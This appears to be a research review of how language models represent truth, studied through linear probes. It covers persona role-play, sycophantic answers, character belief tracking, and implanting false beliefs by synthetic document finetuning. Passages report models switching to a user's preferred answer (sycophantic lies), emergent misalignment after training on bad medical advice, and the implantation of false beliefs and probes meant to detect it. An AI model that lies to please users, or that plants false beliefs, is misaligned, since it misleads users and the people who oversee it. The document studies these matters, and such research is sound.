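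But the models' successes and failures matched on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so one model's success was a good guide to another's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on the factual ones and none on the mathematical ones. The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that each model retrieves different memories.

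The "consensus" here is agreement between models in which questions they answer correctly, so it isn't the same as common belief among people. Models trained on similar text probably repeat many of the same popular myths, and when every model repeats a myth, the question drops out of the comparison. The 5% advantage therefore comes from questions that one model answers correctly and another doesn't, and it doesn't show what happens when the models share an error.

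Other studies controlled for the text and the model's confidence. In small models, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt, such as the kind of question. The paper contrasts correctness with refusal. The model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so its activations must contain some information about refusal. Correctness also depends on the world, and the model need not represent whether its answer is correct.

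*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found small gains from combining activations with information from the outputs of a Qwen and a Llama model. The AUROC rose by 0.002 and 0.004 on a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, where there was little room to improve, and by 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the signal from activation probes across 14 models.

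*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that when models wrote their own answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did, so a probe's accuracy can be misleading. The paper's more convincing result comes from a task designed to remove such clues. An ant moves around a grid, and a proposed answer gives its final position. Nothing about the answer alone shows whether it is right, and a control that used only the answer scored exactly at chance.

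On short paths, the model's output preferences scored 0.59 and a probe scored 0.70. On paths too long for the model to follow silently, the scores were 0.54 and 0.58. So a model can contain some correct information that its output doesn't express, at least about an ant's path. A comparable test for myths would need true and false answers written in the same style, and nobody has yet removed stylistic clues from such answers as thoroughly.

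### Truth or the model's own verdict?

A probe could also detect whether the model itself would accept an answer. Like common belief, the model's judgement usually matches the truth on easy questions. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for cases where the model's judgement differs from the truth.

Lu asked four models with up to 14 billion parameters questions about mathematics and film actors, and sampled eight answers to each question. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu selected one of each and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. If the question was 14 × 14, a model might reject its correct answer of 196 or endorse a wrong answer of 197. Lu kept only pairs in which the model gave a clear verdict on both answers, meaning that its probability of saying yes was at least 0.7 or at most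 0.3. Lu took the activations from the end of each answer, before the model received the question about its belief.

A probe for truth should rank the correct answers the model rejected above the wrong answers it endorsed. Directions trained in the usual way often did the opposite. Lu also computed a direction by subtracting the average for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, as Marks and Tegmark had done. When trained on one subject and tested on the other, this direction matched the model's verdicts in all eight comparisons.

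Lu then estimated separate directions for correctness and for the model's verdict. The verdict direction worked across subjects in every model, while the correctness direction scored below chance in every cross-subject test. The same pattern appeared on general exam questions and on TruthfulQA, without retraining.

The algebra is the same as for common belief, except that s now stands for the model's verdict. A probe trained on data where the verdict matches the truth mixes both signals, and Lu's results suggest that the verdict signal is often stronger. Lu's cases were selected for confident disagreement, so they don't show how often a probe would go wrong in normal use.

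If this finding holds for popular myths, a probe trained on ordinary facts would give the knuckle myth the same label, true or false, that the model gives it. The probe's accuracy on well-known myths would then depend mainly on the model. Current chat models correctly label many of those myths false, so the probe could appear to detect truth when it was only matching the model's labels.

It may also explain why the results on TruthfulQA vary so much. Cho and colleagues trained their probes on TruthfulQA labels, so the probes could learn anything that separated those answers, including style. Lu's directions came from mathematics and films, so they could not have been fitted to features of TruthfulQA answers.

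A probe's output can also change during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that, in dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, a probe's output moved with the answer the model kept. One would expect this if the probe detected the answer the model was committed to, but the result comes from a single model.

### Different kinds of truth

Researchers disagree about whether models have one truth direction or many. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that both views can be correct, because a model can have some directions that apply to many subjects and others that apply to only one.

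They collected true and false examples of five kinds:

- Definitional: "A triangle has three sides"
- Empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- Logical: "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
- Fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- Ethical: "I told the jury the correct information"

In the ethical examples, the labels show whether people generally consider the behaviour right. Gemini-3-Pro, a language model, wrote the examples of the other four kinds, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous ones. For Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind of example generally worked well on the others.

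Frodo is fictional, so the statement that he carried the ring is not true of the world in the way that the one about boiling water is. One explanation for the probes' transfer to fiction is that they detect whether a claim is accepted in the relevant setting, which is Tolkien's novel for Frodo and the physical world for water. Ying and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. Another explanation is that the model interprets the sentence before judging its truth. People usually understand a sentence about Frodo to mean "in the story, Frodo carried the ring", which is literally true, and a model could do the same.

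The ethical examples support the first explanation a little more. "I told the jury the correct information" could be true or false depending on the speaker, and its label reflects only whether the behaviour is acceptable. A signal for approval or acceptance would apply to this sentence and to the ones about triangles and Frodo. Lu also cites earlier evidence that models use a shared dimension for subjective evaluations and agreement with factual claims.

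If a truth probe detects acceptance, its score for the knuckle myth should depend on the setting the model infers. The myth might count as accepted in a conversation between parents but rejected in a medical journal. Ying and colleagues did not include a separate set of popular misconceptions, so their results don't show whether this happens.

### When a model bends its answer to the user

The probes failed on two other tests. In the first, Llama answered questions on science, technology and mathematics, then answered them again for a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular option. Ying and colleagues counted switching to the user's option as a sycophantic lie and keeping the first answer as honest. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had AUROCs of about 0.55.

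The labels in this test record whether the model abandoned its earlier answer, which may have been wrong, so even a perfect truth probe could disagree with them. Still, the result suggests that if a model repeats a popular myth just to agree with a user, a probe trained on facts might not detect the change.

The other test began by telling the model to pretend to be dishonest. True statements then counted as lies, because they broke the instruction. Under these reversed labels, a probe that detected literal truth would score near 0, and one that detected honesty towards the user would score near 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they detected neither reliably.

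The training that turns a base model into a chat assistant may be part of the reason the probes fail on sycophantic answers. In the base versions of the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, probes trained on the factual and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on such answers. In the chat versions, the scores were 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. Chat training seems to move these answers further from other falsehoods in activation space. A probe that works on a base model may therefore miss some of a chat assistant's errors.

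### What joint training recovers

A single probe trained on all of these tests did well on every one. The accuracy of its first direction ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a scenario about concealing insider trading. So a probe's failure on a new kind of statement doesn't prove that the model lacks a general truth direction, because the probe's training data may have been too narrow to reveal it.

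Ying and colleagues show that the usual measure of the angle between two truth directions can mislead, because it gives equal weight to thousands of dimensions in which the activations barely vary. When they gave more weight to the dimensions with more variation, the similarity between two probes almost perfectly predicted how well one would work on the other's data (an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the usual measure). Researchers sometimes infer from a nearly perpendicular angle that truth directions are unrelated, as Azizian and colleagues did in 2025 for different tasks, but such directions may still agree in the dimensions where the activations vary most.

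However, the general direction worked poorly for changing what a model says. On 1,024 factual questions, Ying and colleagues pushed the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along various truth directions. They measured how this changed the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one subject raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects were small, and they were largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. Neither kind of direction reliably turned wrong answers into right ones.

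Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction could be a blend of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. A probe can use such a blend to label statements even if the model never uses it. The general direction also includes information about sycophantic answers, which may interfere with recalling facts. In either case, a direction that correctly labels many kinds of truth may not be one the model uses to answer questions.

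This makes it risky to rely on one probe for every purpose. Studies that Lu reviews found that truth directions also vary with the layer, the type and complexity of the task, and the instructions in the prompt, and that the separation between true and false statements can weaken when the statements differ from the training data. A probe that fails to flag the knuckle myth may have learned common belief, or the sentence may be unlike those it was trained on.

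Some statements are also neither clearly true nor clearly false. Marks and Tegmark used a collection of varied claims that had a third category for such statements, but they left that category out. One of the claims they kept as true was "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which is true in botany but usually false in cooking. Levinstein and Herrmann give "France is hexagonal" as another hard case. A two-class probe still scores such statements somewhere between true and false. A middling score could mean that the claim is vague, that its truth depends on the setting, or that the model has never learned the answer.

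## How do models represent what a person, a period or a group believes?

Many scientists of Charles Darwin's day believed that an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether carried light waves. Physicists have since abandoned the idea, but a language model playing Darwin can still assert it. While the model plays Darwin, a truth probe should score the aether claim as true if the probe detects whatever people accept in the current setting, as the transfer of probes to fiction might suggest, and as false if it detects what is true of the world.

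*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports this test. It comes closer than the other studies to comparing truths with common false beliefs inside a model, because it uses hundreds of false claims that real groups of people once believed.

### Falsehoods that a period believed or rejected

The study used 15 personas. Ten were historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of each of several kinds. Four of them matter most here:

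| Kind of statement | True today? | Would the persona accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Believed falsehood | No | Yes |
| Rejected falsehood | No | No |
| Accepted truth | Yes | Yes |
| Rejected truth | Yes | No |

The main comparison is between falsehoods that people in the persona's period believed and falsehoods they rejected. Both sets are false and cover the same topics, so any difference between them should come from what people believed at the time.

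The researchers trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection, then applied them to the new statements. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the main tests on the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

They induced the personas in several ways. One was a prompt describing the character's identity, period, way of speaking and limits of knowledge. Another was a list of up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life that never gave the name. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each persona on 300 answers written in character. When they asked Llama who it was, it answered in character 100% of the time with the descriptive prompt, 98.4% after fine-tuning, and only 50.4% with 32 biographical answers, from which it never identified some of the more obscure people.

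### Scores without a persona

Sturgeon and colleagues scaled probe scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. After persona fine-tuning, believed falsehoods scored 0.43 in Llama, and the fine-tuning had raised them by only 0.05. Subtracting gives 0.38 for the unmodified model, which would put these old falsehoods more than a third of the way from false to true.

The subtraction is valid only if both figures come from the same layer and are scaled the same way. The paper describes one general scaling method but does not confirm that the layer was the same.

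Even if the subtraction is valid, it doesn't show that popularity raises a claim's score. An appendix gives raw probe scores, apparently for the unmodified model. Believed falsehoods averaged −1.10, rejected falsehoods −0.97 and accepted truths +0.41. If rejected falsehoods are set at 0 and accepted truths at 1, the position of believed falsehoods is:

(−1.10 − (−0.97)) / (0.41 − (−0.97)) = −0.09

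Believed falsehoods therefore scored slightly lower than falsehoods that nobody in the period accepted. The two kinds scored nearly the same at every layer in both models, so whatever raised the believed falsehoods to 0.38 must have raised the rejected ones about as much.

The two scales differ because they use different statements as their zero point. The first uses simple falsehoods of the kind that Marks and Tegmark collected, such as one placing a city in the wrong country. The second uses falsehoods about the same topics as the period's beliefs. Chat formatting also shifts the raw scores, so the researchers advise comparing score differences between statements instead of interpreting single scores.

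This is fairly good evidence that the probe does not just detect whether a claim was ever popular. It is weaker evidence about present-day myths. Modern books usually describe the aether as a discarded theory, so a probe for what people believe now would also give it a low score. The study did not test a separate set of misconceptions that many people still hold, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

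The model contains information about which falsehoods people believed in the past. A second probe, trained to separate believed from rejected falsehoods, was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. Ying and colleagues found that such angles can be misleading, but the nearly equal truth scores also fit the idea that models represent truth and belief along different directions.

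However, the second probe may have learned something simpler than belief. The instructions for writing believed falsehoods specified superseded theories and genuine misconceptions, while those for rejected falsehoods also included made-up historical events. A probe could partly separate the two by detecting whether a statement is a scientific theory. The result also doesn't show that the model ties each belief to its holder. To show that, the same claim about the aether would have to count as believed for Darwin but not for Thucydides, who lived more than two thousand years earlier.

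### What a middle score could mean

The score of 0.43 is an average over many claims, some of which may score close to true and others close to false, so it does not necessarily mean half belief in each claim.

Differences in probe score between claims give some indication of how firmly the model will stand by them. The researchers had each fine-tuned model assert a believed falsehood, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The models stood by roughly 7% of claims whose probe scores were one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. This might be because plausible claims both score higher and are easier to defend. But plausibility is less likely to explain the whole relationship, because a weaker one remained when the researchers instead used the amount by which fine-tuning had changed each claim's score.

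Familiarity and frequency are other possible explanations. Many books discuss the aether, while an invented event in Victorian politics may appear in none. If familiarity alone raised the score, believed falsehoods should have scored higher than rejected ones in the unmodified model, but they did not. This argument isn't conclusive, because some of the rejected falsehoods were well-known myths already debunked by the persona's time. The researchers did not count how often the claims appear in training text.

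The claims may also be harder to judge. A model can easily recognise that a city is in the wrong country, but it may separate true from false less sharply in nineteenth-century physics. Falsehoods would then score above 0 and truths below 1. Accepted truths scored 0.86 after fine-tuning, which is consistent with this explanation.

### The protection gap

Giving the model a persona lowered the scores of nearly all statements, but it lowered those of believed falsehoods least. Sturgeon and colleagues call the difference a protection gap:

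protection gap = (change for believed falsehoods) − (change for rejected falsehoods)

At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was +0.86 with the descriptive prompt, +0.93 after persona fine-tuning and +0.46 with 32 biographical answers. These figures appear to be differences in the probe's raw output, the logarithm of the odds that a statement is true. A gap of 0.93 means the odds for believed falsehoods rose by a factor of about 2.5 relative to the odds for rejected ones, not that the claims moved 93% of the way from false to true.

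The changes at layer 30 show where the gap comes from:

| Statements | Descriptive prompt | Persona fine-tuning | 32 biographical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed falsehoods | −0.91 | −0.07 | −0.50 |
| Rejected falsehoods | −1.88 | −1.67 | −1.38 |
| Accepted truths | −1.61 | −1.00 | −1.84 |

The probe's scores for believed falsehoods did not rise in any of these cases, and the gap appeared because scores for rejected falsehoods fell further. Scores for accepted truths also fell more than those for believed falsehoods. This is hard to explain if the probe had begun to follow the persona's opinions, because Darwin would have accepted both.

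The gap also depends on the measurement method. On a scale from falsehoods the unmodified model rejects to truths it accepts, persona fine-tuning produced a gap of only +0.08 at layer 30 of Llama and +0.03 in Qwen. Retraining the probes on the fine-tuned models eliminated the gap at layer 56 of Llama. The figures come from different layers, probes and possibly prompts, so no simple formula converts one into another.

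Control experiments suggest that much of the effect in Llama comes from the general setting rather than the particular person. The 32 answers about the right person gave a gap of +0.88 at layer 30. A mixture of answers about the other 14 personas gave +0.67, about three quarters as much, and neutral facts about things like Antarctica gave +0.33 to +0.36. In Qwen, only the right biography produced a positive average gap, but results varied widely between personas, with a gap of +4.03 for an Athenian chronicler and −1.55 for the Victorian spiritualist.

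A model that fully adopted a persona's view of the world should also give lower truth scores to true statements that the persona rejected. Neither the two kinds of prompt nor the persona fine-tuning significantly lowered these scores. Together with the small increase of 0.05, this suggests that ordinary role-play mostly changes what a model says and leaves its truth direction largely unchanged.

### Training that changes more than the role

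The researchers also tried a more intensive method called character training. They wrote a short description of each persona's voice and worldview, and another model produced answers that followed it. They trained the original model to prefer these answers to its own out-of-character ones, then fine-tuned it on descriptions of itself written in character.

For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in many other areas. They trained their Llama version on bad medical advice, and afterwards 6% of its answers to unrelated open-ended questions were misaligned.

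| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | Stands by false claims when challenged | Reasons from false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The shifts in this table are not strictly comparable. The figure for character training is a protection gap at layer 30, which measures how far believed falsehoods moved relative to rejected ones. At layer 56, the same gap was +0.201. The +0.28 for emergent misalignment is a direct increase at layer 56 on different statements. Those statements denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible for them.

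Character training also made the model score rejected truths lower and deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the unmodified model. This looks more like adopting a worldview than reciting lines. But the size of the internal change is uncertain, because the gap at layer 56 was only +0.04 with the unmodified model's probe and +0.39 with the same direction rescaled to fit the trained model. The original probe did not show the lower scores for rejected truths at all. The persona prompt also stayed in place during these tests, so they don't show whether the model would still favour the period's errors after dropping the character.

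With emergent misalignment, truth scores changed most clearly for claims about atrocities. Scores for false conspiracy theories, such as the claim that a studio staged the moon landing, rose by 0.16 in Llama and 0.18 in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, but by only 0.02 in Qwen 3 8B. Scores for ordinary factual errors, such as wrong capitals, rose by 0.01 in Llama. Training on bad advice can therefore make some popular falsehoods score as more true without having the same effect on ordinary errors. The paper does not attribute this difference to popularity, and scores for the conspiracy theories may have risen because they share a tone of distrust or hostility with the claims about atrocities.

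When challenged, the model maintained false claims of every kind, including simple factual errors whose probe scores had barely moved. The 56% and 82% in the table cover all 13 categories of claim. Some of this persistence may be a general tendency to stick to its answers, although the model maintained these false claims more often than ordinary true ones.

If a model playing a character consistently acts on a false claim, it is unclear whether the belief is the model's or the character's. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, propose a way to investigate this using only the model's outputs. They chose three areas with 500 cases each and asked models 16 different questions about every case. In one area, the questions included whether a patient had kidney disease, whether to order a test and whether to accept a bet. They then checked whether one number, treated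 as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, this number generally ranked pairs of answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time.

The same test could compare a model with its personas. If one number predicted the model's answers both in and out of character, there would be little reason to attribute a separate belief to the character. In their illustration, Smolin and Wilder compared separate continuations of the same line of reasoning rather than personas. They found that a model's apparent beliefs changed as it reasoned, so two conversations with the same model can differ in belief even without a persona.

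### The beliefs of a character in a story

A clearer test of whether a model ties beliefs to their holders is to have it track a character's belief and the facts at the same time. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) does this with stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. Each version comes with a statement about what the pitcher contains.

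The researchers trained two kinds of probe on the attention heads of Mistral-7B, a small chat model. One kind predicted whether the statement matched the facts of the story, and many heads outside the first few layers contained this information. The other kind predicted whether the statement matched Noor's belief, and fewer heads contained this information. It did no better than chance on most heads but was over 80% accurate on a group in the middle layers.

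They then tested whether the model used this information. Without any changes, Mistral answered 33% of questions correctly when the character's belief was false and 95% when it was true. Pushing its activations along the direction for the character's belief made no useful difference. Another direction marked statements that the character believed but that were false in the story. Pushing the activations along that direction raised accuracy to 66% when the belief was false and lowered it to 85% when the belief was true. Random directions had little effect.

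The result was weaker in a second model, DeepSeek-7B. Its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories for which it answered both versions correctly rose only from 37% to 38%. The change seems to have mostly made the model favour the outdated answer, whether or not the character had seen what happened. In Mistral, that share rose from 31% to 58%, so the direction did more than make the model favour one answer overall.

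Zhu and colleagues show that a model can represent a belief separately from the facts. Because the labels for the belief depended on what a particular character saw, this is better evidence of a belief tied to its holder than the role-play results are. But the questions about each story covered only one main character, so the probe might have detected that someone missed the change without detecting who it was. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes evidence that larger and instruction-tuned models represent beliefs better and more reliably.

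The cup experiments of Steele and colleagues come closer to identifying the holder of a belief. In one version, Carol saw one of two people paint the cup and missed the other. When the researchers changed which painter she had seen, the model's answer about her belief changed in 99% of cases. Beliefs stated in the text also shared much of their representation with beliefs the model had to infer from what someone saw. In base models, directions fitted to one kind controlled the other with 74% to 97% of their usual effect. Since the same directions also controlled answers about the real colour, the model seems to select whose version to use when it reaches the question, rather than permanently labelling the belief with its holder's name.

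This selection may extend beyond people's beliefs. Sahin and colleagues took the difference in activations between outdated and up-to-date photographs and added it to the model's activations on stories about what people believed. This pushed the model towards the outdated answer slightly more than the difference from the belief stories themselves did (23.2 against 20.9 in raw output scores). A difference from computer code scored 15.6. Transfer to photographs and code was weaker, but the results support the earlier evidence that the model detects outdated records in general.

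In all these stories, the prompt supplied both the belief and the facts, but a model asked what Victorians thought about light has to retrieve that belief from its training.

### Political perspective

Researchers can use political groups to study views that a model has learned from training. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) trained probes on the attention heads of three open chat and language models. They found directions along which a model represents more liberal and more conservative viewpoints, with similar perspectives closer together.

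Such a direction describes the source in the mixture formula, but it doesn't show where the model stores any particular claim those writers make. Conservatives can also disagree with each other about facts, and many of their differences with liberals are about values, which may not be true or false.

In a follow-up, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang steered a model along directions that predict DW-NOMINATE scores, a standard measure of the political positions of members of the US Congress. Zhang wanted to test whether these directions influence other political tasks, such as detecting bias in text. An effect would show that the model uses its representation of a political perspective, but researchers would still have to test factual claims separately.

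*Persona Perspectives* (2026) examined how a model represents individual words when it adopts a liberal or conservative persona. The study measured the representations of the 10,000 most common English words along 33 axes, each running between two sets of opposed words. Patterns that matched the persona appeared only in the second half of the model's layers. This suggests that a persona takes effect fairly late, as one would expect if the model first interprets the words and then adjusts them to the speaker.

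But the study measured associations. A persona might move the word "tax" closer to unpleasant words without changing the model's estimate of how much anyone pays. The shift comes from the context the persona creates and isn't evidence that the model has attached a false relation to a group.

### Truth directions and the surrounding text

A truth direction can also move when no person or group is involved. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put one statement before another and measured how the first changed the probe's score for the second. One prompt described a picture of four children playing in water, then stated that the children were wet. The researchers calculated:

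premise effect = p(second statement | first statement) − p(second statement alone)

If the probe gives "The children are wet" a probability of 0.5 on its own and 0.8 after the sentence about the water, the premise effect is 0.3. An unrelated sentence should have no effect, so if one moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.56, the error is 0.06, a fifth of the premise effect.

In four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, the probes generally responded to the preceding statement, but also to unrelated sentences and even random characters. When the researchers moved the first statement's activations along the truth direction, the second statement's score also changed. The direction therefore seems to play some part in how a model draws conclusions from a text.

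This behaviour is useful, because a reader who learns that children are playing in water should become more confident that they are wet. But it makes a truth probe hard to interpret when a model plays Darwin, because a long description of Victorian England is also preceding text. Schouten and colleagues deliberately avoided statements about named people, so the effect they found comes from a change of setting, not from anyone's beliefs. Some of the protection gap, especially the part that appeared with neutral facts, could come from the same sensitivity to preceding text.

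### Familiar fiction and invented places

Some settings disturb a model's judgements more than others. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared statements from well-known fiction with statements about invented things that nobody had written about before. For example, one statement from fiction placed the city of Bikini Bottom, from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, in the Pacific Ocean, while an invented one placed the city of Norminsk in Jamoates.

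The researchers put 100 statements of one kind, such as invented or fictional, in a prompt, then asked the model whether a real-world statement was true, false or neither. They measured how often a model stopped accepting a true statement that it had accepted without the added statements. Across 21 open models, the median rate for statements about cities and word definitions was 49% to 67% after invented statements and 17% to 34% after fictional ones. The difference was less clear for medical statements.

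A model may recognise Bikini Bottom as part of a story and keep it separate from real geography, but it has no such story for Norminsk. This fits the forum conjecture that a model separates lore from fact by detecting when the lore applies. But after a hundred sentences about places that don't exist, a model might come to treat "neither true nor false" as the expected answer. That would count as giving up a true belief even if the model's information about the real city had not changed.

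Dies and colleagues found much smaller effects with probes. They retrained a probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true, then checked whether it still classified real truths correctly. The share of truths it stopped accepting was below 2% for cities, 4% for medical statements and 8% for definitions. Familiar fiction again tended to disrupt the probe no more than invented statements did, but the differences were small and less consistent.

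The prompt test changed what the models read, while the retraining test kept the same activations and changed the probe's labels. The retrained probe's low rates show that real truths remain easy to separate from false statements even when the probe also has to accept fiction, but not that a model's representation of what is true stays stable while it reads fiction. Neither test named anyone who believed the added statements, so both concern the setting and don't show how a model would treat the same claims if they were presented as one person's mistaken opinion.

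## What happens inside a model when a false claim is spread through its training data?

Nobody knows exactly how many documents about knuckle cracking a given language model was trained on, or how many of them repeated the myth that cracking causes arthritis. So when a model treats a popular error in a particular way, researchers can't tell whether the cause is how often people repeat the error or how well it fits the model's other knowledge. They can control both by inventing a falsehood and writing the training documents themselves. Krestnikov did this with small models trained from scratch, which learned errors that followed a consistent rule about as readily as the truth. Larger models that have already been trained raise a further question, because they have often learned the truth and the falsehood has to displace it.

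### Building a false world

The main study, *Believe It or Not* by Slocum and colleagues, used a method called synthetic document finetuning. For each false claim, the researchers began with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, including reasons for it and some of its consequences. A language model then wrote and revised documents that might exist in such a world, such as textbooks and news articles. The researchers trained the chat model Llama 3.3 70B to predict these documents, as in pretraining. They used 40,000 documents per claim, about 20 million tokens, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents to stop the model from mentioning the claim in unrelated conversations.

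They implanted 24 false claims in this way, one at a time, and sorted them into four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Claims | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | 5 | Syria's government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Nothing the model has read |
| Before the training cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | News reports |
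| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge |

The study measured belief depth, which is how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. One part is generality, or whether the model uses the claim in other tasks. One implanted claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. The trained models generally used the implanted claims in such tasks, though less reliably when the claims were egregiously false.

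With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, increasing their variety made little difference to performance on direct questions but greatly improved it on indirect ones. This fits Zhang, Li and Wu's finding that models can repeat a plainly stated fact without being able to reason from it.

Belief depth also includes robustness. The researchers trained a model on the false claim that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022. They then told it that it had just learned something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. It still answered that the amendment had passed, while a model that had only read the claim in its prompt correctly answered that voters had rejected it. Trained models also kept asserting most implanted claims, apart from some egregious ones, through a four-turn debate with another model. Longer reasoning made little difference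 in a second model, Qwen3-32B, which changed sides partway through in at most 10% of cases.

To test whether the trained models were only pretending to believe the false claims, Slocum and colleagues created situations in which a false answer would cause real harm. A model told to pretend often dropped the subtle claims and those about events before the cutoff, but the trained models did so much less often. This is evidence against simple pretence, but it isn't conclusive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers have to check an implanted belief with much the same tests as any other belief, and that it may also be role-play or depend on context.

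### What two kinds of probe find

The third part of belief depth is internal representation. Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on the 70-billion-parameter model, using statements unrelated to the implanted claims. They gave the model multiple-choice questions followed by either the true or the implanted answer, and applied the probes to its activations at the end of the answer. In most cases outside the egregious grade, the probes classified the implanted answer as true and the true answer as false.

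By this measure, the model represented the implanted falsehoods as it represents truths. But an ordinary probe only shows whether a claim resembles true statements more than false ones, so the implanted claims could still differ from truths in some consistent way.

To look for such a difference, the researchers trained what they call adversarial probes. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 topics, with the correct labels, and tested it on the remaining one, a method called leave-one-out training. A probe could therefore succeed only if the implanted falsehoods shared something that carried over to a topic it had not seen.

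These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. They failed on all the claims about events after the training cutoff and on three of the five about earlier events. The failures on later events are not very surprising, because nothing in the model's training data contradicted those claims. The researchers had also picked surprising real events, so a false version in which the event never happened could seem more likely than the truth. The three failures on earlier events are better evidence that a falsehood can replace a known truth without leaving a difference that a linear probe can find.

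The implanted true claims served as a control. Without them, every claim from the synthetic documents would have been false, so a probe could have succeeded just by recognising that a claim came from those documents. When the researchers removed the true claims from the probe's training, it became better at detecting falsehoods about events before the cutoff, though it still largely missed two of the five. Training on the documents therefore seems to leave a detectable trace in the model that is separate from whether a claim is true.

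Even with this control, a probe may distinguish a claim without detecting disbelief. A blog summary by Anthropic, an AI company, treats accurate probes as a sign that the model "knows" which claims are false, but the paper is more cautious. It breaks one probe's direction down into simpler features. Some respond to false statements and conspiracy theories, which would fit disbelief, but others respond to hypothetical situations or to whether something is normal or unusual. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may partly have detected that a claim was presented as surprising, which does not imply disbelief.

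A failed probe is not conclusive either, because the difference might be in another layer or might not be linear. The researchers also used the two kinds of probe on models of different sizes, and trained the smaller one without the ordinary web text. These differences could explain part of the contrast between the results.

### Cake at 450°F and gravity with an inverse cube

Two of the claims show how a falsehood can conflict with other knowledge. If gravity weakens with the nth power of distance, the time T that a planet takes to complete a circular orbit of radius r follows this rule:

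T ∝ r^((n + 1)/2)

Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Under the real inverse square law, Jupiter's year lasts 5.2^1.5, or about 12, Earth years. Under an inverse cube law, it would last 5.2², or about 27. Astronomers observe 12. A model that treats the false law as true therefore has to change many other facts as well, or make an exception for each. The cake claim contradicts many recipes, but few facts outside cooking depend on it.

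The trained models handled the two claims differently. The one trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. In one example, Qwen3-32B mentioned that 350°F was common advice for cakes but settled on 450°F after weighing both. These examples illustrate how conflict with other knowledge could matter but don't measure its effect, because they come from different models and tests, and the researchers classed both claims as egregious.

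For all 24 claims, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the original model gave to the false answer on multiple-choice questions before any training. That probability predicted how well the model would adopt the claim, with an R² near 0.6 on most tests. The model's own plausibility ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, were less predictive.

But a low starting probability may arise because the true answer appeared very often in the model's training data, or because it fits closely with the model's other knowledge. Both reasons apply to gravity. For the cake temperature, the first seems much more important, but the study did not vary the two separately.

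Training on more documents partly made up for a claim's implausibility. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and belief in egregious claims kept increasing beyond that. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using a larger set for plausible claims, but not for egregious ones. For one false claim about a programming practice, the share of answers that agreed with it fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers replaced the 40,000 documents with 2,000 repeated ones.

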